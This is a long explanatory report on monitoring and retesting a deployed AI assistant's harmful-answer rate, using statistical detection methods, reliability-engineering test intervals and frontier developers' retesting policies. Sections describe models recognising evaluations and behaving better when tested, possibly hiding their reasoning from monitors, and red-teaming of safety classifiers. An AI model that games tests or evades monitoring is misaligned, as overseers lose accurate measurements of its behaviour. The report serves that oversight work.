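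Publishing a model's results under both the old and new methods would show whether the model or the threshold had changed. A company can also decide in advance what evidence would justify changing the threshold. If the invented company found that its harmful-answer rate was growing by 5% a month instead of 10%, the same calculation would raise its four-month alert threshold from 1.2% to about 1.4%. Getting a result of 1.3% just before a product launch would not justify raising it.

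## How a shrinking margin is detected

The hypothetical company can only estimate the assistant's rate of harmful answers from samples, and the estimate will vary a little between samples even if the true rate stays at 1%. The company has to detect a real rise early without raising so many false alarms that its staff stop responding to them.

### How many requests a test needs

Suppose the company wants to tell a rate of 1% from a rate of 2%. It accepts a 5% chance of a false alarm while the rate is 1%, and wants a 90% chance of an alarm once the rate is 2%. The usual formula for the number of requests is:

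n = [1.645 × √(0.01 × 0.99) + 1.282 × √(0.02 × 0.98)]² / (0.02 − 0.01)² ≈ 1,180

Here 1.645 and 1.282 are the numbers of standard errors that leave a 5% and a 10% chance of a mistake, respectively. The company sends 1,180 harmful requests and raises an alarm if the assistant answers 18 or more (about 1.5%). Smaller changes take far more requests to detect. A rise from 1% to 1.5% would take about 4,080 to detect with the same reliability.

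The 5% chance of a false alarm applies to a single test. If the company draws 1,180 new requests every month and nothing changes, the chance of at least one false alarm in a year is 1 − 0.95¹², or 46%. Sending the same requests every month would produce fewer false alarms, but it would miss any change in what users ask for.

The company could make each test stricter, with a 0.42% chance of a false alarm, to bring the yearly chance back to about 5%. It would then need about 1,950 requests a month to keep the 90% chance of catching a rate of 2%.

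### Control charts and running totals

Factories have long handled this problem with *control charts*, which compare each result with a limit that a stable process should rarely cross, usually three standard errors from its normal level. For 1,180 requests, the limit is about 1.87%, so the company would raise an alarm at 23 harmful answers. The chance of a false alarm would be about 3% a year. But if the rate rose to 1.5%, the company would take about eight months on average to notice, because it would judge each month separately instead of combining the evidence from several slightly bad months in a row.

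A *CUSUM* chart (short for "cumulative sum") adds up the small excesses:

S(t) = max(0, S(t−1) + x(t) − k)

Here x(t) is the number of harmful answers in month t, and k lies between the normal number and a worrying one. With 1,180 requests a month, the company expects about 12 harmful answers at a rate of 1% and about 18 at 1.5%, so it could set k at 15. Monthly results of 17, 16, 17, 17 and 17 would give running totals of 2, 3, 5, 7 and 9. An alarm set at 8 would go off in the fifth month, although no single month reached 18. The total can't fall below zero, so a long run of good months doesn't offset a later rise.

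With these settings and a steady rate of 1%, a false alarm would occur about once in 13 years. Separate monthly tests with a cut-off of 18 would produce one roughly every 20 months. The CUSUM chart would catch a rise to 1.5% in three or four months on average, about twice as fast as the control chart.

### Tests that can stop at any time

A company that samples live conversations will want to check the results every day, or after every answer, and act as soon as they look bad. An ordinary statistical test is not reliable when used this way. Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021), in *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, simulated a bound that should be wrong 10% of the time. It was wrong that often when they calculated it once, but when they recalculated it as data arrived, up to 1,000 observations, the share of runs in which it had been wrong at least once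 soon rose well above 10%.

One remedy is to divide the permitted probability of a false alarm among the looks at the data. Monitoring has no set end, so the shares have to keep shrinking. In one scheme that Podkopaev and Ramdas tried, the first look gets 61% of the total and the twelfth gets 0.4%. This controls false alarms but makes real changes harder to detect, because it ignores the overlap between successive looks.

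They use a *confidence sequence* instead. This is a range for the true rate that the operator recalculates after each observation, and the chance that it ever excludes the true rate stays below a chosen level. The operator can therefore look as often as they like and stop whenever they like. The alarm rule is:

raise an alarm when L(t) > U + ε

U is a cautious upper estimate of the error rate before release, and L(t) is a cautious lower estimate of the rate since then. ε is the increase the operator will tolerate. A change in the inputs that doesn't affect the error rate shouldn't raise an alarm, however large it is.

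Podkopaev and Ramdas tried this on a network that reads handwritten digits. They distorted the images in several ways and allowed the error rate to rise by 10 percentage points. Only shifting the digits to one side consistently raised an alarm, though a person would arguably find this the mildest distortion. In a second experiment they added fog to photographs, and only the thickest fog consistently mattered. An operator judging by eye which inputs had become harder would probably have worried about the wrong ones.

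The choice of U matters a great deal for the assistant. The original test of 1,000 requests was compatible with a rate as high as 1.8%. If the company allows an increase of one percentage point above that, it will get no alarm until there is strong evidence that the rate exceeds 2.8%. Podkopaev and Ramdas mention that an operator can use a fixed limit instead, such as 2%, but the alarm still requires strong evidence that the rate has already passed the limit. A company that wants to keep some of its margin should therefore apply the rule to its alert threshold. It also shouldn't treat the absence of an alarm as evidence of safety, since it may only mean that the company has too little data.

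Another weakness is the slow response to late changes. If the inputs keep drifting, the guarantee covers the average rate since release. Suppose the assistant runs at 1% for ten months and then jumps to 3%. With steady traffic, the average would take another ten months to reach 2%.

To get round this, Podkopaev and Ramdas describe starting a new test at every step and raising an alarm when any of the tests does. False alarms will then happen eventually, but their frequency can be limited. If each test has a 0.1% chance of ever raising a false alarm and the company starts one test a day, the average time to a false alarm is at least 1,000 days. *Sequential change detection via backward confidence sequences* (2023) applies a related method to the same problem and finds that the expected delay is shorter when the error rate rises more. So a published jailbreak that pushes the rate to 10% would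 be detected quickly, while a gradual rise to 1.2% might take a very long time to detect.

### When nobody has checked the answers

All these methods assume that someone knows which answers were wrong. A bank learns only years later whether a borrower repaid a loan. For the assistant, someone has to read each sampled answer and judge whether it was harmful.

Amoukou, Bewley and colleagues (2024), in *Sequential Harmful Shift Detection Without Labels*, replace the missing judgements with a second model that estimates the deployed model's errors. In their main experiments, the second model explained only 10% to 26% of the variation in the real errors. They therefore use it only to separate cases with large errors from the rest, which is easier, and track the share of cases it flags instead of averaging its estimates.

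In an illustration with photographs, the share of blond men, a group that the first model handled badly, was increased. Tracking the share of flagged photographs raised an alarm almost as soon as using true labels would have, while tracking the average estimated error took much longer.

They then created more than 7,000 artificial shifts in four datasets. Tracking the flagged share caught 83% of the harmful shifts, and 11% of its alarms were false. Tracking the average caught 67%, and 41% of its alarms were false. The comparison is imperfect because a shift seems to have counted as harmful for a method only if that method would have caught it with true labels.

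Amoukou and colleagues compared the two methods on US census data, using the same definition of harm for both. For each state, they trained a model on 2014 data to predict who earned more than $50,000, then applied it to other states and later years. Their method detected 48% of the harmful shifts, compared with 1% for the average-based method, but it still missed about half.

The guarantee against false alarms assumes that the second model won't wrongly flag a larger share of cases after release than before. Amoukou and colleagues found only small violations of this assumption in realistic settings. For the assistant, failing to flag harmful answers seems more dangerous than flagging harmless ones. If the company uses an automatic grader to look for harmful answers, a jailbreak that disguises the answer may also get it past the grader, in which case the flagged share won't rise.

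An operator who receives an alarm also needs to know what has changed. *WATCH* (Prinster, Han and colleagues, 2025) bases its method on a betting game. The operator ranks each new case by how strange it is compared with a set of reference cases, to get a number p between 0 (stranger than all of them) and 1. If nothing has changed, every value of p is equally likely.

Suspicion that new cases are stranger than the old ones can be treated as a bet that p will be small. A gambler starts with one dollar, and each case multiplies the money by 1.5 − p. As long as nothing has changed, the average multiplier is exactly 1, and the chance that the money ever reaches $20 is at most 1 in 20, no matter how long the game lasts. If new cases are stranger than the old ones, p tends to be small and the money grows quickly. Nine cases in a row with p = 0.1 would each multiply it by 1.4 and take it past $20.

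The basic version of this game also raises alarms about harmless changes. Prinster and colleagues give more weight to the reference cases that resemble the new inputs, so that the method can adapt to a mild shift. A second game watches only the inputs. They illustrate this with a simulated model that predicts sepsis from a patient's age:

- More young adults arrive. The model already handles them well, so the method adapts and raises no alarm.
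- Many more old patients arrive than the model saw in training. The shift is too extreme to adapt to, and the method raises an alarm.
- A new microbe makes children unusually ill. The method raises an alarm although the patients' ages haven't changed, which points to a change in the disease.

Prinster and colleagues also report better results than existing methods on real datasets. They later added an assumption missing from their theory and say this correction does not affect the experiments.

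A newer approach has a model supply most of the labels and uses a small set of human labels to correct its bias. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2026) applies this "prediction-powered" approach to monitoring, and keeps the aim of limiting false alarms while detecting harmful shifts as fast as possible. Suppose an automatic grader checks the assistant's answers to all 100,000 harmful requests in a month and marks 0.8% as harmful. People then check a random 2,000 and find a rate 0.5 percentage points higher than the grader found in the same sample, so the corrected estimate is 1.3%. This looks like the most practical approach for a company with many conversations and few reviewers, provided that the reviewers' sample is random.

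These methods come from work on models that predict a label or a number. A chatbot's answers are harder to score, and two careful reviewers may disagree about whether a given answer was harmful.

### Harms too rare to count

Some harms are so serious that the company hopes to see none in its tests, but the true rate can be above zero even when none appear. If the true rate is p, the chance of seeing no harm in n independent trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. This falls to 5% when p is about 3/n, so a company that sees none can be 95% confident that the rate is below about 3/n. Statisticians call this the *rule of three*.

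With no harmful answers in 1,000 test requests, the true rate could still be 0.3%. At 100,000 harmful requests a month, that would mean 300 harmful answers a month. Showing that the rate is below one in a million takes three million requests without a failure. For n test requests, the upper bound on the failure rate is 3/n if there are no failures and about 4.7/n if there is one. If reviewers overlook half of all failures, the 3/n bound doubles to 6/n.

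The rule also assumes that the tested requests are a random sample of future requests, but attackers don't choose theirs at random. Suppose one wording in ten million gets past the assistant's safeguards. A random test of three million requests would probably miss it, and the rule of three would put the failure rate below one in a million. An attacker who found that wording could use it every time. A test without failures is therefore weak evidence about the safeguard margin unless somebody competent was trying to cause a failure.

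Developers look for a shrinking margin by *red-teaming*, which means attacking their own system to find its weaknesses. Some also run bug bounties, which pay outsiders for weaknesses they report. Anthropic's *Previous goals* (2026), an archive of the company's completed and retired safety goals, compares bounties with automated red-teaming for the classifiers that guard its models against requests about biological weapons. Anthropic ran bounties between April and September 2026, then had an automated red-teaming system try the same eight questions against the same three generations of classifiers. The automated system matched the best human submission in one of the 24 combinations and beat it in the other 23. It took 24 to 48 hours, while the bounties had taken weeks to months.

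Anthropic judged the comparison itself and has promised a fuller account, and the result covers only one area of misuse. Still, the difference in time matters for retesting, because a company can repeat a serious attack on its own safeguards after every filter change if the attack takes two days, but not if it takes months. Outsiders may also automate their attacks, so the company would need to keep improving its own attacks.

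The standard set by past bounty hunters changes over time, and an automated search that beats it may still miss weaknesses. If the search finds nothing, the company can record how much effort it spent, but it can't calculate a failure rate from that because the attempts weren't a sample from any population.

### Replaying real conversations

Red-teaming shows whether an attack exists, not how often ordinary users receive a bad answer. OpenAI researchers tried to forecast this for new models in 2026. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, describe a method they call Deployment Simulation:

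1. Take a random sample of recent conversations with the current model and remove identifying details.
2. Keep each conversation up to one of the user's messages and delete everything after it.
3. Let the new model write the next reply.
4. Have an automatic grader count how often each kind of misbehaviour occurs.
5. After release, run the same grader on real conversations and compare.

The study used about 1.3 million conversations from four models in the GPT-5 series and tracked 20 kinds of misbehaviour, from hateful content to lying about using tools. The standard test for comparison was OpenAI's "Challenging Prompts", a set of real prompts that had made earlier models misbehave.

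In 13 cases, a kind of misbehaviour became at least 1.5 times more or less common after release. The simulation predicted the direction of change correctly in 12 of them (92%) and the standard test in 7 (54%). Across all 27 comparable cases, including those with small changes, the simulation was right in 20 and the standard test in 16. Three of the standard test's six errors in the first group concerned extremist content. The test had recorded no unsafe answers on that subject from any of the models, so it could not show a change in either direction. A fixed test has the same defect when it is used to retest a system that already scores perfectly on it, because it can't register any improvement and may miss a real decline.

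The forecasts of actual rates were less impressive. For GPT-5.4, Williams and colleagues fixed their final predictions after the model's release but before anyone on the team had seen the results. They compared these predictions with a naive forecast of no change from the previous model. The simulation was closer for 11 of the 20 kinds of misbehaviour, but not better on average. Among the 11 kinds whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, it was closer for 8. Doing better on these larger changes is roughly what a company needs from a warning system, though the company would have to accept some false warnings about rates that hadn't changed.

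The worst error concerned "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser to do a sum and behaves as if it had searched for the answer. The simulation predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the real figure was 35.2, about 21 times as many. The error came mainly from differences between the simulated and real technical environments. If the environments had matched perfectly, no forecast for GPT-5.4 would have been wrong by more than a factor of about 2.5. Errors like this may be fixable, but a company with a safety factor of 2 could not rely on a forecast that might be off by a factor of 21.

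Matching the environment is hardest for agents, because the result of each step depends on files and websites outside the conversation. Letting an untested model act on live systems could cause the harm that the test is meant to predict. Williams and colleagues instead used a second model to imitate the tools' responses. They gave it the original conversation, a copy of the code as it stood at the time, a record of past responses and read-only access to some services. A third model tried to tell the real sessions from the simulated ones. It mistook the simulated session for the real one 49.5% of the time when the second model had these resources and 11.6% of the time when it didn't, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

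One of their side results was that, for many kinds of misbehaviour, the rate varied more during a single model's deployment than from one model to the next. OpenAI had adjusted the models' standing instructions during that time, so users alone may not explain the variation. Whatever the cause, a company that tested only when it changed models would have missed much of it.

OpenAI points out that the technique could measure any property of a model in use, not just these 20. Outsiders can run a less accurate version using public conversations. Williams and colleagues replayed 100,000 conversations per model from WildChat, a public collection from 2023 and 2024, and their forecasts were wrong by a factor of 2.4 on average, compared with 1.75 for recent private data.

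Even a very large replay can miss rare failures. Williams and colleagues calculated that about 700,000 conversations would let them rule out new kinds of misbehaviour more common than roughly 0.003%. The rule of three would give 0.0004%. Their figure is higher because they assumed that a new problem must appear at least ten times before an audit reliably notices it, and because they allowed for up to ten new problems at once. A catastrophic failure that occurs once in ten million conversations has only about a 10% chance of appearing in a sample of a million.

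### Tests that a model recognises

Another advantage of replaying real conversations is that they don't look like tests. Williams and colleagues gave GPT-5.2 complete records of its own earlier work and asked whether each came from a test or from real use. Depending on the test, it classified 98.9% to 100% of the records from standard tests as tests, compared with 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of simulated ones. The clues were often obvious, such as exam-style questions or a request to produce a file called solution.py.

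A model that can recognise a test when asked may not think about it unprompted, so Williams and colleagues also searched the model's written reasoning. In two groups of tests designed to provoke scheming or cheating, the model mentioned that it was probably being tested in 1.2% and 26.8% of cases, compared with 0.018% of real conversations. Graders also judged that such thoughts affected the model's decisions more often in these tests than in simulated conversations.

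A retest can greatly underestimate the rate of harmful answers if a model behaves better when it detects a test. Suppose the assistant gives harmful answers to 2.5% of the harmful requests it classifies as real, but to only 0.2% of those it classifies as tests. If it classifies 99% of the test requests correctly, the company will measure a rate of about 0.2%. If it misclassifies 5% of real requests as tests, the rate in actual use will be about 2.4%, which is over the tolerance.

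An update can also distort the comparison over time. If it makes the assistant better at spotting tests, the measured rate may fall while the real rate stays the same or rises. The company would then record a wider margin even though the real one had stayed the same or shrunk. If the same grader also marked a random sample of real conversations, a growing gap between the rate in that sample and the test rate would be a reason to distrust the test, even if both rates were still below 2%.

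Reading a model's reasoning for signs of suspicion helps only while the reasoning is legible and honest. Williams and colleagues, who rely on this reasoning for some of their own graders, warn that future models may reason less clearly or learn to hide their intentions.

### What monitoring still misses

Sampling real conversations avoids many of these problems, but operators can't always do it. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), compiled for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), lists what experts find hard about monitoring, based on three workshops with practitioners and a review of 87 papers. It does not measure how common each problem is.

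Several of the difficulties concern what the methods above require. Practitioners often lack reliable correct answers to compare a system's output with. They also asked how to establish a baseline and how to set the "deviation thresholds" that should lead to a review. Without a baseline, U in Podkopaev and Ramdas's rule cannot be calculated, and a company that starts monitoring only after release may treat an already degraded system's behaviour as normal.

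Limited access to information also makes a shrinking margin harder to detect. A developer may not know how its customers use a model, and a customer may know little about how the model works. Logs can contain personal data that the law or a contract prevents a company from sharing. Anthropic offers many customers "zero data retention", and writes that doing so for everyone would greatly hamper its efforts to detect misuse. OpenAI's simulation excluded business customers and everyone who had not allowed the use of their data, so its rates may not hold for them. A company could miss much of the risk if its riskiest customers are also its most private ones.

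User complaints are not enough to detect a shrinking margin. One workshop participant expected people to ignore pop-up surveys unless they were unhappy. The bias is worse for harmful requests, because someone who gets help with a fraud has no reason to complain. Incident reports also miss harms spread thinly over thousands of people, none of whom may notice anything wrong.

Rao and colleagues also list deceptive behaviour, since a system that behaves differently when it detects monitoring could mislead both testers and the people monitoring live traffic. For open-weight models, which a developer can't recall, the problem is simpler but probably harder to solve, because nobody sees all the conversations.

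The participants had no agreed answer on how often an operator should re-evaluate a system, or whether to do so on set dates or in response to events. Rao and colleagues quote questions from earlier work about what should trigger a re-evaluation and when it is safe to stop.

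## How to choose the time between tests

Engineers who maintain shutdown valves and standby generators have formulas for how often to test them. One limits the share of time a system spends in an unsafe state, another minimises total cost, and a third schedules tests before a declining system reaches its limit. The company with the hypothetical assistant could use any of them, but it would have to guess some of the inputs.

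### Failures that stay hidden

A valve that stops a tank from overflowing may sit unused for years. If it jams, nobody finds out until the next test or the next emergency. IEC 61508, an international standard for safety equipment, therefore rates such a valve by its average unavailability, the chance that it won't work when needed.

Lundteigen and Rausand, in *Calculation of PFD using RBD*, derive the usual estimate. If failures occur at a constant rate λ, the chance that the valve has failed by time t after a test is 1 − e^(−λt), or roughly λt when that is small. This chance climbs from zero just after one test to about λT just before the next, where T is the test interval. Its average is therefore:

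average unavailability ≈ λT / 2

A valve that fails at a rate of 2 × 10⁻⁶ an hour and is tested every year (8,760 hours) would fail to respond in about 9 emergencies out of 1,000 (a probability of about 0.009). Lundteigen and Rausand calculate that about 56 yearly intervals would pass before the first failure, so a long run of clean tests is normal and no reason to stop testing.

Repair time can also contribute to unavailability. *SIL Calculations and use of IEC 61508 6* (2024) adds the mean repair time R to half the test interval T, which gives an unavailability of λ(T/2 + R) for a single device that is out of action during repairs. In one of Lundteigen and Rausand's examples, an undersea valve is tested every six months and takes a month to repair, so repairs account for about a quarter of its unavailability.

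For the assistant, a "failure" is when its harmful-answer rate rises above the 2% tolerance. Suppose the company expects this once every two years, so λ is 0.5 a year. With tests every three months, the assistant would spend about 6% of its time over the tolerance, or 23 days a year, even if repairs were instant. Cutting this to 1% would require a test every 15 days. If each repair took longer than about a week, the repairs alone would keep the assistant over the tolerance more than 1% of the time, however often the company tested it.

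The formula also assumes that a test finds every failure. HSE's *Partial Proof Testing Example*, from Britain's workplace safety regulator, describes a valve that engineers can test fully only every four years, when the plant shuts down. With full tests alone, its average unavailability is 0.032. Partly closing the valve every three months reveals some kinds of failure and lowers the figure to 0.015. But even hourly partial tests would only lower it to 0.014, because they don't check for the other kinds of failure.

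The company's fixed set of 1,000 requests is a partial test of this kind. Suppose half of all crossings come from updates, which the fixed set can detect, and half come from new jailbreaks or new kinds of request, which only a full assessment can detect. With the fixed set run every month and a full assessment every year, the assistant would be over the tolerance 13.5% of the time. Running the fixed set every hour would only reduce this to 12.5%. A full assessment every three months, with no other tests, would reduce it to about 6%.

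### Weighing tests against harm

A company that tests constantly wastes money, and one that hardly ever tests lets harm accumulate. If a test costs c and an undetected crossing causes harm worth h a year, the yearly cost is:

cost = c/T + λhT/2

The first term falls as the interval grows and the second rises. Setting the derivative, −c/T² + λh/2, to zero gives the cheapest interval:

T = √(2c / (λh))

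Suppose a full assessment costs $50,000, the company expects one crossing every two years, and a crossing does $2 million of harm for each year it goes undetected. The best interval is √(100,000 / 1,000,000) ≈ 0.316 years, or about 3.8 months. *Inspection Policies*, a textbook chapter on maintenance, derives the same formula as an approximation. Its exact equation gives 3.7 months.

The company would then spend about $158,000 a year on tests and suffer the same amount in undetected harm. The total changes slowly near the minimum, so a poor guess raises it only modestly. If crossings were four times as frequent as the company estimated, the best interval would be half as long, but keeping to 3.8 months would put the total only 25% above the new minimum.

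The result depends much more on whose harm the company counts. Most victims of a fraud are not the company's customers, and the company may never have to compensate them. If it counted only a tenth of the $2 million, the formula would give one test a year. NTNU's *Standard model for maintenance interval optimization* has a term for the cost of safety losses, separate from those for repairs, lost production and material damage. A company using such a model should include harm to outsiders in that term, even if it never pays for that harm.

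Repair time adds λhR to the yearly cost but doesn't affect the best interval. If each repair takes a month, it adds about $83,000. Cutting repairs to a week would save about $64,000 a year, which is more than the price of a test.

### Counting back from the tolerance

If a decline is gradual, the company can work backwards from the date when it expects to reach the tolerance. If the assistant's rate grows by 10% a month, it rises from 1% to 2% in about 7.3 months (ln 2 / ln 1.1). Testing every 3.6 months, half that time, leaves room for one missed detection, as in Wang's rule for cracks.

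The company can't choose the test interval separately from the alert threshold. A crack inspector starts counting when the crack becomes detectable, but the company starts at release, when there is nothing to detect. At the first test, after 3.6 months, the rate would be 1.41%, still below the company's original alert threshold of 1.5%, and the next test would come just as the rate reached 2%. With the stricter threshold of 1.2%, calculated earlier for a four-month wait, the first test would usually catch the rise.

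Even with the stricter threshold, a second test at 7.3 months leaves no time to repair anything. If a repair takes a month, the company should subtract that month before halving, which gives (7.3 − 1) / 2, or about 3.1 months.

Half the warning period is only a convention. Reliabilityweb's *RCM On-Condition Task Interval Determination* explains how US naval aviation calculates the number of inspections that should fit into the period:

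n = ln(P) / ln(1 − θ)

Here θ is the chance that one inspection notices the problem, and P is the acceptable chance that all of them miss it. The article's example is a structure held together by 12 hidden bolts. It may collapse if four come undone, which would take two years from the first sign of loosening. An inspector notices the problem 90% of the time, and the owner accepts a risk of 1 in 100,000. The formula gives five inspections, one every 0.4 years, while the usual convention would give one a year.

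If each of the assistant's tests also had a 90% chance of detecting the rise and the company accepted a 1% chance of missing it, the company would need two tests in the 6.3 months left after allowing for repairs. For a 0.1% chance of missing it, the company would need three, or one every 2.1 months. If each test had only a 50% chance of detecting the rise, a 1% risk would require seven tests, less than a month apart. The formula overstates the early tests' chance of detecting the rise, since a test after one month would have to distinguish 1.1% from 1%. Sending more requests in each test may be cheaper than testing more often.

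### Clocks that count change

Aloha counted flight hours, but the damage to its aircraft depended mostly on the number of flights. An AI developer could make a similar mistake by counting months if its models improve faster in some months than in others.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) based the timing of tests on both effective compute and calendar time. It called for a comprehensive assessment when a model was "notably more capable" than the last model assessed this way. A model met this standard if it showed a fourfold or larger increase in effective compute on automated tests in risky domains, or if six months' worth of fine-tuning and other elicitation methods, such as better prompting and scaffolds, had accumulated. Anthropic used calendar time for the second condition because it had no more precise way to estimate the effect of these improvements. The company's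 Responsible Scaling Officer could also decide that an assessment was needed.

A fourfold increase here means that the model does as well on the relevant tasks as if its developer had used four times the training compute. If effective compute grows by a factor of G each year, the fourfold step takes:

months = 12 × ln 4 / ln G

In a footnote, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) gives the example of a year in which computing power and algorithmic efficiency both triple, for ninefold growth overall. If progress were twice as fast, growth over the year would be 81-fold. Fourfold growth would take about 7.6 months at the slower pace and 3.8 months at the faster one.

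If effective compute grew ninefold a year, the six-month limit would be reached before the compute limit. At 81-fold growth, the compute limit would be reached first, and at sixteenfold growth, both would be reached at the same time. With only the six-month limit, effective compute would triple between assessments at the slower pace and grow ninefold at the faster one, which is a strong argument for having the compute limit as well.

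The assessment also takes time. Version 2.2 set a target of finishing testing and reaching a decision within about a month of the trigger. At 81-fold annual growth, effective compute would rise another 44% in that month, for a total increase of almost sixfold since the last assessment. If a model was just below a danger threshold, the Responsible Scaling Officer could limit further training to less than the usual fourfold step until stronger safeguards were in place.

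A compute clock suits a developer that keeps training new models. It is much less useful for an assistant whose weights stay the same, because the clock advances only when somebody reruns the tests with better tools.

The company could instead schedule tests by usage. It might retest after every 300,000 harmful requests, a number it now receives in three months and would receive in six weeks if traffic doubled. This is stricter than the cost formula, which shortens the interval only by a factor of √2, to about 2.1 months, when the harm doubles. Other changes happen all at once and need their own triggers. METR's sample policy suggests light tests after each round of post-training and before giving a model new tools.

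### What the formulas take for granted

The cost formula gave 3.8 months and the lead-time formula gave 3.6, but the close agreement is a coincidence that depends on the invented numbers. The formulas rest on different assumptions, all of which are doubtful for AI.

The first two assume that crossings arrive at a steady rate. For a valve, λ describes gradual ageing or random breakage. *Qualitative Considerations on PFDavg and Bernoulli-pfd* argues that software doesn't fail in this way, because a faulty program is usually modelled as having the same chance of failing each time it runs, however long ago the last test was. For the assistant, λ therefore has to describe outside events and the company's updates. These probably come in clusters, for instance after a product launch or when someone publishes a new attack method.

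When the rate of crossings changes over time, *Inspection Policies* proposes making the frequency of tests proportional to the square root of that rate. If crossings are four times as likely in the two months after a launch, the company should test twice as often during those months. In the chapter's example of a part that wears out, the best schedule makes the wait between the first and second checks half as long as the wait before the first, and later waits shorter still. The assistant may instead need frequent tests after each release and fewer once it has stabilized.

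The lead-time formula requires a known growth rate. If the assistant's rate grew by 20% a month instead of 10%, it would double in 3.8 months, and the interval would fall to 1.9 months before any allowance for repairs. METR suggests that developers forecast when their models will reach a higher risk tier and give the 10th, 50th and 90th percentiles. If a company plans around the 50th percentile, there is an even chance that its model will reach the higher tier sooner. If the 10th percentile for reaching the tolerance were three months, an interval of 1.5 months would be safer than one of 3.6 months.

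Treating repeated tests as separate chances to catch a problem assumes that they miss problems independently. If each test catches a problem 90% of the time but half of the misses come from a shared blind spot, the chance of missing a problem never falls below about 5%, no matter how many times the company tests. Lundteigen and Rausand show a similar effect in a system that needs two of its three sensors to work. If 10% of sensor failures disable all three at once, those failures account for about 87% of the system's unavailability.

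Tests of dangerous abilities may also be too easy to show that a model has passed a threshold. *Quantifying detection rates for dangerous capabilities* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2024) simulates a model whose danger rises by one unit per step on a scale of 0 to 10, with the threshold at 5. It compares two sets of tests, one of which detects danger at four times the rate of the other. On average, the better set detects the crossing after half a step and the weaker set after a step and a half. If testing becomes sparse above level 6, the weaker set has a 40% chance of never detecting the crossing. If the threshold lies in the sparsely tested range, even the better set misses the crossing more than 80% of the time.

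Bova and colleagues chose these numbers as illustrations, but the problem is realistic because the hardest tests are often the most expensive to build. A developer in this position would gain more from building harder tests than from repeating easy ones every month.

### Sudden jumps and continuous monitoring

The lead-time formula doesn't work if a published jailbreak takes the assistant from 1% to 10% at once, because there is no warning period to divide. The formula for hidden failures works better here because it is designed for sudden failures. But it measures only how long a failure lasts, so a day at 10% counts the same as a day at 2.1%.

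In the cost formula, jumps change the average harm, and a few large ones can account for most of it. Suppose nine crossings in ten cause $1 million of harm a year and the tenth causes $50 million a year. The average is then $5.9 million a year, and the best interval falls from 3.8 to 2.2 months. A jailbreak would still go unnoticed for 1.1 months on average. If it led to 10,000 harmful answers a month, and one in 100 of those resulted in a fraud or injury, there would be about 110 victims in that time, whereas the company had decided to accept 20 a month.

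HSE says that the aim of testing a safety device is to find a failure before the device is needed. Its rule of thumb is that the demand rate multiplied by the test interval should be much less than one. The assistant receives 100,000 harmful requests a month, so its test interval would have to be much shorter than 26 seconds. Separate tests can't be run that often, so the company has to monitor live conversations instead.

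By the cost formula, testing every 3.8 months costs about $316,000 a year in tests and undetected harm. With monitoring that detects a crossing within two weeks on average, the undetected harm would be about $38,000 a year, so monitoring would save the company money if it cost less than $278,000 a year. Reviewing 1,180 answers to harmful requests each week, enough to tell a rate of 1% from 2% fairly reliably, would cost about $123,000 a year at $2 per answer. Reviewers would notice a jump to 10% within a day or so, because they would find about 17 harmful answers a day instead of the usual two.

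Maintenance engineers have also moved away from relying only on fixed schedules. According to WBDG, a reference site on building design, Nowlan and Heap concluded that maintenance based only on a maximum operating age would "have little or no effect on the failure rate". The approach WBDG describes combines fixed intervals with checks on the condition of equipment. Fixed intervals remain useful for whatever those checks can't reveal.

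For the assistant, this includes rare and catastrophic misuse. Suppose someone seriously tries to get its help with a biological weapon once every five years. With a thorough test of the safeguards every three months, the demand rate times the test interval is 0.05, so a test would probably find a broken safeguard before the attacker did. Monitoring might show nothing unusual until the attempt, when it could be too late.

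The monitoring system can also fail without anyone noticing, because a grader that has stopped detecting harmful answers reports the same results as when there are none. The company can check the grader every day with little effort by giving it a few answers known to be harmful.

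## The retesting rules that developers and regulators apply

Developers of the most advanced models follow rules that tie retesting to a date or an event, rather than calculating a test interval from costs and error rates as the hypothetical company could. The four most important documents are the European Commission's *Code of Practice*, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* and OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*.

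The Code is voluntary, but signing it is one way for a developer to comply with the EU's AI Act. Signatories justify each model's safety to the EU's AI Office in a "Model Report". Anthropic also publishes "Risk Reports", which cover all its public models together.

| | Fixed dates | Events | What the developer must redo |
|---|---|---|---|
| European Commission | Every six months for the most capable models, with exceptions | Something materially undermines the case for the model's safety | The risk assessment, except for parts that still hold, and the Model Report |
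| Anthropic | Every three to six months | The company releases a significantly more capable model, or finds that an internal model poses significantly greater risks | On the fixed dates, the Risk Report. After an event, an analysis of that one model |
| Google DeepMind | No stated interval for testing a model | A later version is materially more capable, and this could undermine the case for its safety | The assessment of dangerous capabilities |
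| OpenAI | A decision every six months on whether to update the Model Report | Something materially undermines the case for the model's safety | A risk assessment, then the Model Report |

### The European Code of Practice

Under Measure 1.2 of the European Commission's Code, developers run light tests at trigger points throughout a model's life. Each developer chooses its own trigger points and justifies them in its safety framework. A trigger point might be the first of every month, each doubling of training compute, or the day a model gets a new tool. The tests can be fully automated and don't have to meet the Code's standards for full evaluations. Depending on the results, the developer may have to investigate further or repeat the whole assessment.

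In a full assessment, the developer identifies the risks, analyses each one and decides whether they are acceptable. If they aren't, it adds safeguards and starts again. The developer must complete the assessment before releasing a model and whenever the Model Report is due for an update.

Measure 7.2 requires the developer to state in advance which foreseeable conditions would invalidate its case that the model is safe. Measure 7.6 requires an update if one of them occurs. The hypothetical company could write that its case fails if the harmful-answer rate passes 2%, if someone publishes a jailbreak that works on a wide range of requests, or if the assistant gains the ability to make payments. Anyone with access to the facts could check whether these conditions had been met. But the Code does not require conditions to be measurable, so a company could write "if the threat landscape changes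 significantly" and decide afterwards what counted as significant.

Measure 7.6 also lists other reasons for an update:

- Further training, new tools or more computing power per answer have materially changed what the model can do or tends to do.
- People are using the model in materially different ways, or have built it into different systems.
- This model or a similar one has been involved in a serious incident or a near miss.
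- Testing methods have materially improved, or new evidence suggests that the old assessment was wrong.

A developer might therefore have to reassess its model because a competitor's model caused harm, or because of new research on testing, such as AISI's work on token limits.

A developer that deliberately changes its model must finish the new assessment before the change reaches the market, so the company would have to reassess the assistant before giving it access to payments. In all other cases, the developer has "a reasonable amount of time" after learning of the problem.

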